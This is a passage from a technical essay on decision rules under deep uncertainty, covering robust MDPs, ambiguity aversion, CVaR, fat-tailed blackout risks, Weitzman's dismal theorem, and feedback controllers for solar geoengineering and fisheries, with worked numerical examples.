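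In an invented fishery, a healthy stock yields 5 a year under a cautious quota, with a 1% annual chance of permanent collapse. A higher quota yields 8. The best estimate of its collapse risk is 3% a year, but anything from 2% to 10% fits the data. After a collapse the fishery yields nothing. Sticking to one quota is worth

V = yearly yield ÷ [1 − 0.95 × (1 − chance of collapse)]

The cautious quota is worth 84. The higher quota is worth 102 if the risk is 3% but only 55 if it is 10%, so an ordinary MDP selects the higher quota and a robust MDP selects the cautious one. The robust choice changes when the top of the risk range is about 4.8%, so managers would gain a lot from data that could rule out risks above that level.

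Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that a calculation can add robustness "at practically no extra computing cost" when relative entropy defines the sets of possible transition probabilities. Choosing the sets is harder than doing the calculation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes one method, which builds a confidence region from past observations and finds the policy with the best worst case inside it. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, includes as an exercise the resulting guarantee that the policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case with a probability no lower than the chance that the region contains the true transition probabilities. The guarantee holds only while those true probabilities stay the same. A region built from northern cod data before 1990 could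 easily have excluded the natural mortality of the years that followed.

### Plans that an agent later abandons

The equation finds the worst case separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the set of possible cases is rectangular, meaning that any worst case for one state can occur together with any worst case for another, just as a rectangle contains every combination of an allowed width and an allowed height.

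Rectangularity matters for dynamic consistency as well as for computing. An agent is dynamically consistent if it does not abandon its plan merely because of news the plan already allowed for. Epstein and Schneider proved that a maxmin planner who updates each probability by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent only if the set of probabilities is rectangular. *Robust dynamic programming* drew its theory from this kind of economics research.

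The urn shows what goes wrong without it. With a prize of 10, a bet on "red or yellow" has an expected value of 6.67, because 80 of the 120 balls are red or yellow. A bet on "black or yellow" may be worth only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls. The maxmin planner therefore plans to bet on "red or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The probability of black is now at least one-third, while the probability of red could be zero, so the planner switches to black. Yet the planner knew that this announcement might come, and both bets would have paid if the ball had been yellow.

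Enlarging the set until it is rectangular stops the switching. The larger set combines any probability of yellow with any later split between black and red. At the outset, "red or yellow" is now worth 0 in the worst case and "black or yellow" 3.33, so the planner prefers "black or yellow" from the start. But the worst case for "red or yellow" is an urn with no red or yellow balls, which contradicts the known count of 80. Epstein and Schneider make the same point with a similar urn. They conclude that consistency is problematic in such cases but natural where people already think about uncertainty one step at a time, as in many economic models.

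Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard these problems as a reason to reject aversion to ambiguity altogether. An agent that does not foresee its own change of mind can pay a small fee for a plan, abandon it, and end up worse off in every possible case than if it had never paid. An agent that does foresee it may pay to avoid the announcement. Forcing the agent to keep to its plan creates another problem. Suppose the yellow prize is available only to someone who pays 3 in advance. The best plan is to pay and then bet on red, which guarantees an average of 3.67. If the fee were 4, the best plan would be to keep the money and bet on black. So after hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent would choose its colour based on whether it had paid a fee it can no longer recover.

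People may learn to be wary of unknown odds because opponents can often influence those odds in ordinary life, and then misapply the habit when betting on draws from an urn that nobody is manipulating. If so, worst-case reasoning suits a power grid under cyberattack better than it suits solar geoengineering.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a designer can have any two of three properties in full: complete freedom in how to treat ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that the agent will carry out. In this view, an agent turns down free information because it expects to use it in a way it now thinks is wrong, not because it dislikes information as such. If the agent could commit to its plan, more information would never make it worse off, because it could ignore the information. Siniscalchi regards the wish for dynamic consistency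 as a matter of taste, not a requirement of rationality.

The reply is logically sound, but it is more convincing for private individuals than for a public adviser. Few governments would accept an SAI system that recommended cancelling a monitoring satellite because the data might change the system's later recommendations. A designer can test for this aversion to information by offering the simulated agent a free survey and checking whether the value of its plan falls. Software could also commit to its original plan by storing it, but officials would then have to explain why they were following a plan that was no longer optimal according to the latest calculation.

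### The cost of pessimism

A rectangular set can include a model that no scientist believes. Suppose SAI makes a region either wetter or drier, and nobody knows which. Half the region's years are too wet and half are too dry. If SAI dries the region, it adds a loss of 2 in dry years and removes a loss of 2 in wet years, so its average effect is zero. The average is also zero if SAI makes the region wetter. But a rectangular set allows the direction of the effect to differ between wet and dry years, so in the worst case SAI makes every dry year drier and every wet year wetter. The planner then assigns SAI a loss of 2 every year, which neither physical theory predicts.

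This happens only when an unknown quantity is harmful in some states and helpful in others. A high natural death rate is bad for fishing whether the stock is large or small, so treating the states separately may do little harm. A designer should therefore check each uncertain quantity before deciding whether rectangularity is acceptable.

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that rectangular assumptions make robust MDPs solvable but have a reputation for being conservative. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes two weaker versions. One ties together the uncertainties of all actions available in a state. The other links states through a few shared factors, which might suit a fishery where water temperature affects every age group. Grand-Clément proves that without any such assumption, for general uncertainty sets, even evaluating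 the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

Pessimism can also hide the value of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random every time. An agent with memory guesses once, sees the result, and chooses correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed score is 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. A controller should therefore be able to use its history whenever the unknown quantity is probably constant, as the physics of particle growth is.

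### Uses in climate policy and solar geoengineering

Several studies have applied minimax regret to emissions cuts. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 model structures from the published literature and sought the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. It used expected values for uncertain parameters and regret for the choice between structures, which is sensible because data are often available for parameters but rarely show which equations are right. Allowing for structural error favoured faster cuts.

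*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) combined six climate models with seven discount rates, which set how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Minimising maximum regret kept warming below 2 °C for most of the weights the paper tried on costs and damages. The range of discount rates partly reflects disagreement about what people owe to later generations. Applying the rule over such a range takes every ethical position in it into account, including the most extreme, and some people would object to that on ethical grounds.

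In both studies a cautious rule supports more action on emissions, but it need not support SAI, which has permanent risks of its own.

Solar geoengineering also involves many governments. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) models their incentives with a single measure of perceived risk and does not use any of the ambiguity rules above. In the model, when nations believe the technology is riskier, those acting without an agreement deploy less of it for fear of unforeseen ecological effects, but the most stable agreement possible also becomes less stable. If every government adopted a pessimistic rule, this might therefore reduce both reckless deployment and cooperation. An AI system advising one government from a loss table like the one above would miss this effect, because the table holds other countries' actions fixed.

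### Matching rules to the three systems

For routine dispatch on a power grid, minimizing expected loss is usually the right rule. Operators can estimate the probabilities from their records, and they make so many similar decisions that good and bad luck largely average out. Robust control is a reasonable addition where a forecast is unreliable, if hard limits cover the failures the model omits. Minimax regret is better suited to slower decisions, such as which transmission lines to build when the future mix of power stations is uncertain.

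A robust MDP suits fisheries because managers repeat the decision every year, they can estimate a range for most of the uncertain quantities, and a collapse may be permanent. The range should include conditions worse than any in recent data. Managers should also see how much the caution reduces the catch. In the invented fishery, crews would lose 3 a year in catch whether or not the danger was real.

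No single formula should settle whether to begin SAI. Weighting outcomes by probability is unreliable because any probability for model B would be little more than a guess, and because people make the decision only once, so good and bad luck can't average out. Comparing worst cases is no better, because the result depends on which disasters the analysts thought of for each side. Robust decision making, combined with a regret table, is a better starting point. Very unlikely disasters need separate treatment, with measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

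An adviser can also separate what the evidence supports from what requires a value judgement. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* formalises this distinction. A choice is objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every set of probabilities the planner considers reasonable, and subjectively rational if it is at least as good in the worst case. In the loss table, moderate injection beats no injection for every p from 50% to 90%, so anyone who accepts that range and those losses should reject the option of no injection. Full injection beats moderate injection only if p is above 69%, so choosing between them requires a value judgement about how much risk of serious harm people are willing to accept.

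An AI system can easily make that judgement without anyone noticing. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score over its training runs. If an engineer trains an agent on 80 simulations from model A and 20 from model B, perhaps only because A runs faster, the agent will act as if A had an 80% chance of being right. In the example, it would learn to inject at full strength. The designer should therefore record the mix of training runs, the probability set and any penalty such as θ as policy choices, and name the person or body that approved them. The system's advice should show which action each rule selects and the probabilities at which that choice changes.

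## Allowing for rare catastrophes

An agent that learns from simulated runs can learn to avoid only the disasters that occur in them. If an event has a one-in-1,000 chance in each run, 1,000 runs will contain no example of it 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The average score over those runs will then look too good.

Tests without failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a system completes n independent runs without failing, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate and is small.) A program that acts every five minutes, like the Jiangsu voltage controller, makes about 105,000 decisions a year. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it could still fail once in 1,000 decisions, or about 105 times a year. Engineers would need more than three million such tests to show with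 the same confidence that it fails less than once a decade.

Even three million runs give no information about a failure that the simulator can't produce. Engineers can learn more from each run by starting it in a dangerous state, such as with two lines already out of service, and weighting the result by how often that state occurs. This takes much less computation than waiting for the state to arise by chance, but the engineers have to think of the dangerous states first.

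### Value at risk, chance constraints and CVaR

Suppose a system's yearly loss is 1 with probability 99%, 50 with probability 0.9% and 5,000 with probability 0.1%. The average loss is 6.44, and the worst case contributes 5 of that.

The 99% value at risk is the smallest loss that the system has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. In the example it is 1, because the two larger losses together have a probability of only 1%. A chance constraint turns the same idea into a requirement:

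P(loss > limit) ≤ ε

The ICES aim of keeping a fish stock above its danger limit with at least 95% probability is a chance constraint with ε = 5%. Such a constraint does not account for how bad the failures are. With a limit of 1 and ε = 1%, the example satisfies the constraint, and would still do so if the worst loss were five million. An optimiser may even select a plan with a larger disaster within the permitted 1% because it gives slightly better results in the other 99%.

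Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst given fraction of cases. For the worst 1%, it is

(0.9% × 50 + 0.1% × 5,000) ÷ 1% = 545

Now double the chance of the worst case to 0.2% and cut the chance of the middle one to 0.8%:

| Measure | Original | Worst case twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 6.44 | 11.39 |
| 99% value at risk | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 545 | 1,040 |

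Tyrrell Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) made CVaR practical for optimisation, originally for investment portfolios. The calculation rests on an equivalent formula:

CVaR = min over t of {t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] ÷ 1%}

With t = 1, this again gives 545. The computer can search for the best t and the best plan at the same time, without sorting the losses first. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the method to models built from a finite set of scenarios, which most planners of grids and fisheries would use. It also notes that CVaR is coherent, which means, among other things, that the CVaR of two risks combined is never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs. Value at risk lacks this property. If each of two independent grids has a 0.9% chance of losing 100, the 99% value at risk is 0 for each grid but 100 for the pair. CVaR is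 90 for each and about 101 for the pair.

CVaR is therefore the better measure, but it needs much more data. In 1,000 runs of the example, the worst 1% is just ten runs. If the loss of 5,000 never appears, the estimated CVaR is at most 50. If it appears once, the estimate is about 545, and if it appears twice, about 1,040. When an agent is trained to minimise CVaR on so few runs, what it learns depends largely on how often the rare loss happens to appear.

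### The sizes of blackouts

On a power grid, the worst case has no obvious size. Large blackouts are rare, but much less rare than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve. Their tail is roughly a power law:

P(size > x) ≈ constant × x⁻ᵃ

When a is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found a value of 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects other estimates, published as exponents of the probability density, which are one higher than a. Subtracting one gives values of a between 0.3 and 1.0 for the energy North American customers went without in 1984–98, 0.6 in New Zealand and 0.8 in China. For seven years of European outages, a is 0.7 for energy and 1.1 for power.

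These differences greatly affect CVaR. For a power law with a above 1, CVaR is a/(a − 1) times the value at risk, so it is 3 times as large when a is 1.5 and 11 times as large when a is 1.1. When a is 1 or less, CVaR is infinite unless losses have a maximum. A real grid can't lose more than its whole demand, so its CVaR is finite, but it then depends heavily on the maximum the analyst assumes.

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports that a simple fit to all the data puts the tail exponent a between 0 and 1, which would imply an infinite average blackout size, whereas statistical methods that focus on the tail clearly indicate a finite average. The tail methods are more credible because the power law does not describe ordinary outages. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the power law fitted only the largest 15% of events measured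 by energy not supplied, and fewer than 10% measured by power lost. Those were 104 and 57 events respectively, which is little data for estimating how bad the next one could be.

Researchers also disagree about why blackout sizes have a heavy tail. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues proposed that grids naturally stay close to the point of large failures. In the mechanism, as summarised in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), power consumption grows while engineers upgrade the most vulnerable lines. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* objects that such a process should produce exponentially distributed times between blackouts, which the North American records do not show. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* instead attributes the heavy tail to city sizes, which also follow a power law. When a cascade splits the grid into islands, the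 largest city in an affected island largely determines how many customers lose power.

If Carreras and Dobson are right, an AI system that lets operators load lines more heavily could prevent many small outages without making large ones rarer, since demand would grow to use the extra capacity. So grid companies should not judge such a system only by the number of outages it prevents.

### AI weather models on record-breaking days

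Forecasts of demand, wind and solar power all depend on the weather, and the days that strain a grid most may be unlike any in the training data. Two studies from 2026 tested AI weather models on such days and seem to disagree.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study counted a record whenever conditions at one location were more extreme than any in the same calendar month during 1979–2017. By that definition, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records. Most of the AI models beat HRES on temperature over the whole year, but HRES beat all of them on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew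 almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped. The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so a second one would be a poor check on the first.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 °C or a record 40 °C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35 °C, which always misses the record. HRES is a single physical simulation, which can reach 40 °C.

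Wessel and colleagues therefore used global land temperatures in 2022 to compare ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible weather. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the European Centre's physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, which are both AI ensembles. Three days ahead, 148 records occurred for every 100 that the physics ensemble predicted, and 97 occurred for every 100 that WeatherNext2 predicted.

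The share of missed records can mislead on its own. Looking only at record days favors days that turned out hotter than expected, so even a perfect ensemble would miss some. A forecaster can also reduce misses by predicting too many records. A statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, but 72 records occurred for every 100 it predicted.

The result also depends on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. One standard reconstruction of the 2022 weather contains 795,818 heat records and another contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against the second reconstruction, the physics ensemble predicted records better than the AI ensembles in some forecasts, mostly for night-time. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, but by a smaller margin, missing 50–52% of records while the physics ensemble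 missed 62–63%.

On current evidence, AI ensembles are the better choice for record heat, while a single AI forecast is a bad input for a controller that has to prepare for extremes. Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and one variable, and their results don't rule out problems further outside the training data. How well AI models forecast other extremes is also unsettled. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues summarised earlier studies in which AI models tracked cyclones better than HRES but made larger errors in cyclone intensity than operational physics-based forecasts. A grid operator should therefore hold reserves for demand above what the hottest ensemble member implies.

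### When the risk calculation is wrong

A safety report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported one in a billion. Allowing for a flawed argument could in principle lower an estimate, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

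A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals' papers do. They distinguish between errors in the theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a widely used search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Bugs that appear only under extreme conditions are especially dangerous in controllers, which face their hardest decisions under those conditions.

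According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking in Oxford said the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small, even if the argument's conclusion is correct.

The same arithmetic applies to grid software. Suppose a vendor calculates a one-in-ten-million chance per year that its controller will black out a grid. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the vendor's simulator omits an important kind of failure, such as the overvoltage cascade of the 2025 Iberian blackout, and that, if it does, the yearly chance of a blackout is 1%. The overall yearly chance is about one in 10,000. Refining the vendor's figure to one in a billion would barely change this. A second team with an independent simulator would help far more.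 If that team also had a 1% chance of missing the failure, the chance of both missing it would be one in 10,000, and the overall yearly chance of a blackout would fall to about one in a million.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes this kind of ignorance can overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the result the dismal theorem. A simple version goes as follows:

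1. Set present consumption at 1, and let C be future consumption after climate damage. An extra unit of it is worth C⁻ᵑ, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and people have only a tenth of today's consumption, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now.
2. Write C as eʸ, so that Y measures growth and a very negative Y is a disaster. The present value of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is proportional to the average of e⁻ᵑʸ.
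3. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, this average is finite. The bell curve falls towards zero faster than e⁻ᵑʸ rises.
4. Nobody knows the spread, so scientists must estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that might be true turns the bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail.
5. An exponential always outgrows a power in the end. The average is therefore infinite, however many observations there are, provided the number is finite.

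Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that society should give up almost everything to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures. Weitzman did not recommend that. He made the value of that extra consumption finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid death. If η is 2 and a life is worth 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is 1% of present consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the minimum is 0.1%. The answer therefore depends on a minimum that nobody can measure.

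Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate and the economy, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), showing that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or aversion to risk is very high. He also objects to the assumption that ruin is infinitely bad. If an asteroid might destroy civilisation and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the theorem's utility function implies that we should pay, even if the probability is 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The theorem also does not include a policy, and if nothing can stop the largest asteroids, the risk they pose has no bearing on what to do.

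Nordhaus also offers a test, using the example of a planner who chooses how far from a fault line to allow building. The planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then lowers the cutoff to 0.1% and 0.01%. If the recommended distance levels off, the rarest earthquakes matter but the analysis can still identify a best policy. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy. Designers can run the same test on a controller by adding ever rarer scenarios and checking whether its recommendations converge.

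Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compared two distributions of warming that both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The thin-tailed one gives a 0.67% chance of exceeding 10 °C, and the fat-tailed one gives 4.1%. He assumed that consumption is 1/(1 + warming) and that η is 2. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. Pindyck's remedy is to cap that value, on the grounds that even near-extinction is not infinitely bad. Applying his formulas with three different caps gives:

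| Value of extra consumption stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C of warming | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |

The cap removes the infinity, as Pindyck claims. With a low cap, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. But the fat-tailed result more than doubles as the cap rises from 5 to 20 °C, which supports Weitzman's complaint that the answer depends on arbitrary limits. Pindyck also says he knows of no data that could show which distribution is right.

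In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) reviewed the debate and found some of the criticisms less damaging than they first appear. One criticism is that society need not sacrifice everything even if the first guaranteed unit has infinite value, because a finite transfer to the future would be enough. Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee such a transfer. Another criticism is that warming by any given date is limited, because heat can accumulate only as fast as greenhouse gases trap it. Millner accepts this but points out that the limit rises with time and that consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature. He considers the objection to the utility function sound. A different function gives finite answers, and the choice between functions is partly ethical because it determines how bad a society's collapse is considered to be.

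These replies rule out the infinity, but where losses have no obvious limit, the advice may still depend mainly on the assumed shape of the tail and on the value placed on ruin. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. An AI system that recommends a climate policy should therefore report how its advice changes with the cutoff, as in the table above.

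### How SAI changes the tails

SAI would reduce the danger from a climate that is more sensitive than expected. In the one-box model, if λ is 0.6 instead of 1.2, the same greenhouse gases eventually warm the planet by 6.2 °C instead of 3.1 °C. A feedback controller could hold warming at 1.5 °C in both cases, with 2.8 W m⁻² of cooling in the sensitive climate and 1.9 in the other. If injection then stopped and the particles disappeared at once, temperature would initially rise 0.35 °C a year in the sensitive climate and 0.24 °C in the other. Termination is therefore worst in the climates where SAI helps most. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) adds that a sudden return of sunlight would also release stored carbon and cause further warming.

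SAI brings other rare risks, such as unexpected damage to ozone or a shift in the tropical rains. Zeckhauser and Wagner (2019), in *Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, argue that climate change also has unknown effects, which make it costlier than standard estimates suggest, since pleasant surprises are hard to imagine. The same reasoning surely applies to the unknown effects of SAI.

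Economic models mostly favour some use of solar geoengineering. Garth Heutel and co-authors compared a ban with its use as insurance before a climate tipping point and as a remedy afterwards. In their model, the best policy combined emissions cuts with solar geoengineering from the start. However, Meier and Traeger warn that models which ignore uncertainty tend to show large benefits and are highly sensitive to the damage they assume solar geoengineering will do. Nobody knows how likely the worst of that damage is, so a favourable average is weak evidence for deployment, though better evidence for research. *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (2024) estimates that cutting uncertainty about its effectiveness by a third by 2030 would be worth around $4.5 trillion, mostly through lower climate damages.

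### Precaution and its limits

Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid any action that might cause a catastrophe until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, deploying stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and delaying it could each do permanent damage. People who think the principle gives a clear answer have usually considered the risks of only one option. Zeckhauser and Wagner likewise argue that decision-makers should give equal weight to errors of action and inaction.

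*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how seriously the public should take warnings of disaster, considers the objection that anyone could block almost anything by claiming it has a tiny chance of causing a sufficiently large catastrophe. It replies that the objection has little force when informed people put the probability far above tiny. An AI adviser should therefore check who supports a claimed risk, and how the catastrophe could happen, before adding it to the scenarios.

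The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle. Like maxmin, it recommends the option with the best worst case, but only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and cannot accept some possible outcomes of the other options. The threats must also be realistic. The decision to close a depleted fishery often meets these conditions. If the government can support crews during the closure, a few years of extra catch matter little compared with a permanent collapse. The conditions fit SAI poorly, because neither deploying it nor refusing to deploy it guarantees an acceptable result.

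Under the safe minimum standard, which economists developed for problems like the fish stock, managers keep a species or resource above the level it needs to survive unless the cost to society is unacceptably high. The ICES danger limit is similar, but ICES makes no exception for cost in its advice and leaves that decision to ministers. Nobody knows what the safe minimum would be for SAI, but planners can still rule out particular designs as a precaution. For example, a programme that relies on one fleet of aircraft could stop overnight. A spare fleet would greatly reduce that danger for a modest extra cost, whatever the probability of losing the first.

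## Designing controllers for climate and fish stocks

Once people have decided what a system should achieve and how much risk they will accept, they need a controller that follows those decisions. For stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and fisheries, this is usually a fixed feedback rule, a short formula that people choose and then tune by adjusting a few numbers. The alternative is a learned policy, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The climate and fish stocks change over months or years, so a network has no useful advantage in speed. Its decisions must be enough better than the rule's to justify relying on a controller nobody can read.

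### Proportional and integral feedback

In the one-box climate model, a fixed rule can leave some of the warming in place if the particles are weaker than expected. Suppose carbon dioxide doubles at once and planners want to prevent all the warming. Greenhouse forcing is 3.7 W m⁻² and the feedback parameter λ is 1.2 W m⁻² K⁻¹, so they plan 3.7 W m⁻² of cooling. If the particles are 30% weaker than expected, they deliver only 2.59 W m⁻², and unless someone adjusts the plan, the planet warms by (3.7 − 2.59)/1.2, or 0.93 °C.

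A proportional controller adds cooling in proportion to the current error e, which here is the warming above the target:

requested cooling = 3.7 + 2.4e

The gain is 2.4 W m⁻² K⁻¹. The particles still deliver only 70% of what the controller requests, so the warming e settles at 0.39 °C, where 3.7 − 1.2e − 0.7 × (3.7 + 2.4e) = 0. Proportional feedback alone can't remove this error, because the extra request would fall to zero if the error did. A gain of 12 would cut the error to 0.12 °C, but the controller would react five times as strongly to every naturally warm year.

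An integral term removes the remaining error by adding up past ones:

requested cooling = 3.7 + 2.4e + 0.3 × (sum of e over all years so far)

While the planet is too warm, the sum of past errors grows, and the requested cooling grows with it. The request levels off only when the error is zero, at 3.7/0.7 = 5.3 W m⁻². With these numbers, warming peaks at about 0.29 °C after six years and falls below 0.05 °C by year 30. Raising the integral gain from 0.3 to 3 lowers the peak to 0.17 °C but makes the planet 0.05 °C too cool around year nine. In reality the swings would be larger, because the particle layer takes about a year to adjust.

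The integral term corrects a steady error whatever its cause, whether weak particles or a sensitive climate. But if the aircraft fleet reaches its capacity, the error persists and the term's running sum of past errors keeps growing. When capacity later increases, the controller overcools the planet until enough cold years have brought the sum back down. Engineers usually prevent this by freezing the sum whenever the equipment is at its limit.

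### Three temperature targets

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, used this kind of controller in a full climate model that simulates the ocean and the growth of the particles. They assumed very high greenhouse gas emissions and tried to hold three temperatures at their 2020 values until 2099:

- T0 is the global average.
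- T1 measures how much warmer the north is than the south. It is an average in which each latitude counts in proportion to its sine, so the north counts positively and the south negatively.
- T2 measures the difference between the equator and the poles. Its weights run from −0.5 at the equator to 1 at the poles.

T1 and T2 are there to prevent the shifted tropical rains and overly warm poles that badly placed injection can cause.

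The controller can inject sulphur dioxide at 30° S, 15° S, 15° N and 30° N. Once a year it calculates how thick the particle layer should be, measured as optical depth, and how the thickness should vary with latitude. It then converts these values into tonnes of sulphur dioxide to inject at each location.

The calculation starts with feedforward. Without injection, the simulated planet warms by 0.0595 °C a year, and one unit of optical depth cools it by about 5.26 °C. Optical depth therefore has to grow by 0.0595/5.26, or about 0.011, each year. Feedback then adds

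0.028 × (latest error in T0) + 0.028 × (sum of all errors in T0 so far)

For example, if the planet is 0.2 °C too warm and the errors so far add up to 1 °C, the controller adds 0.034, as much as three years of feedforward adds. The formulas for the other two targets are similar, with gains of 0.13 and 0.39. They also correct for interference between the targets, because a uniform layer changes the contrast between the hemispheres too.

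Over the 80 years, the typical errors were 0.19 °C in T0, 0.06 °C in T1 and 0.04 °C in T2. In the last year, the controller injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, mostly at 30° N and 30° S. The global optical depth was then 0.52, compared with a peak of about 0.2 in simulations of the Pinatubo eruption.

Kravitz and colleagues set the feedforward too high. They had estimated it from ten-year simulations, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, so they underestimated the particles' long-run effect. Optical depth should have grown by about 0.0079 a year, and their figure was 39% higher. The feedback corrected the mistake without anyone having to diagnose it. That is good evidence for this kind of controller, because planners of a real programme would also have to work from short records.

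Feedback did not correct outcomes that had no target. Particles cool the high latitudes only when the sun is up, so meeting an annual target made summers there too cold and winters too warm. September Arctic sea ice grew beyond its 2020 extent, and global rainfall fell below its 2020 level.

### The same controller in other models

Researchers have since used this controller in large sets of simulations. One set has 20 runs of the same climate model. Another, with ten runs of a newer model, starts injection in 2035 and holds warming near 1.5 °C. Repeated runs help separate the effects of SAI from natural variability, but they can't reveal errors that all the runs share.

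Kravitz and colleagues did not test their controller in a second model, though they called such a test crucial. Henry later compared two models using the same strategy and three targets. The American CESM2 met its temperature targets, but considerable Arctic warming remained in the British UKESM1. The controller in UKESM1 changed the injection latitudes after 2050 because it was acting mainly on the difference between the hemispheres and no longer on the equator-to-pole target.

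The 2017 formulas show how such a priority can arise. Injection can't be negative, so some combinations of targets are impossible to meet. In those cases, the controller keeps the uniform part of the layer and reduces the parts that correct T1 and T2. This puts some temperatures ahead of others, and a government might well disagree with that ranking. Because the whole controller fits on a page, an outside reviewer can find the ranking and object to it. In a neural network, a similar priority could be anywhere among thousands of parameters.

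A fixed formula can also limit a controller to the wrong options. Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* that the best strategies differed substantially between the American and British models. Feedback can shift sulphur among the four chosen latitudes, but it can't add a fifth, even if injecting there would work better.

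### An optimal schedule for the wrong goal

Designers can also calculate the best schedule without training anything. Soldatenko and Yusupov did this in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017), using a model much like the one-box model. They required the temperature in 2100 to equal that in 2020 and minimised total effort, measured as the particle layer's squared reflectivity, summed over time.

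The optimal layer grows exponentially until 2100, when it contains 42.5 million tonnes of particles under the high-emissions scenario. Because early cooling partly wears off by 2100 and late cooling hardly does, the optimal plan concentrates cooling near the end. The planet is too warm in the meantime, but the calculation doesn't penalize this. The plan ends with the layer at its thickest, when stopping would cause the most severe termination shock.

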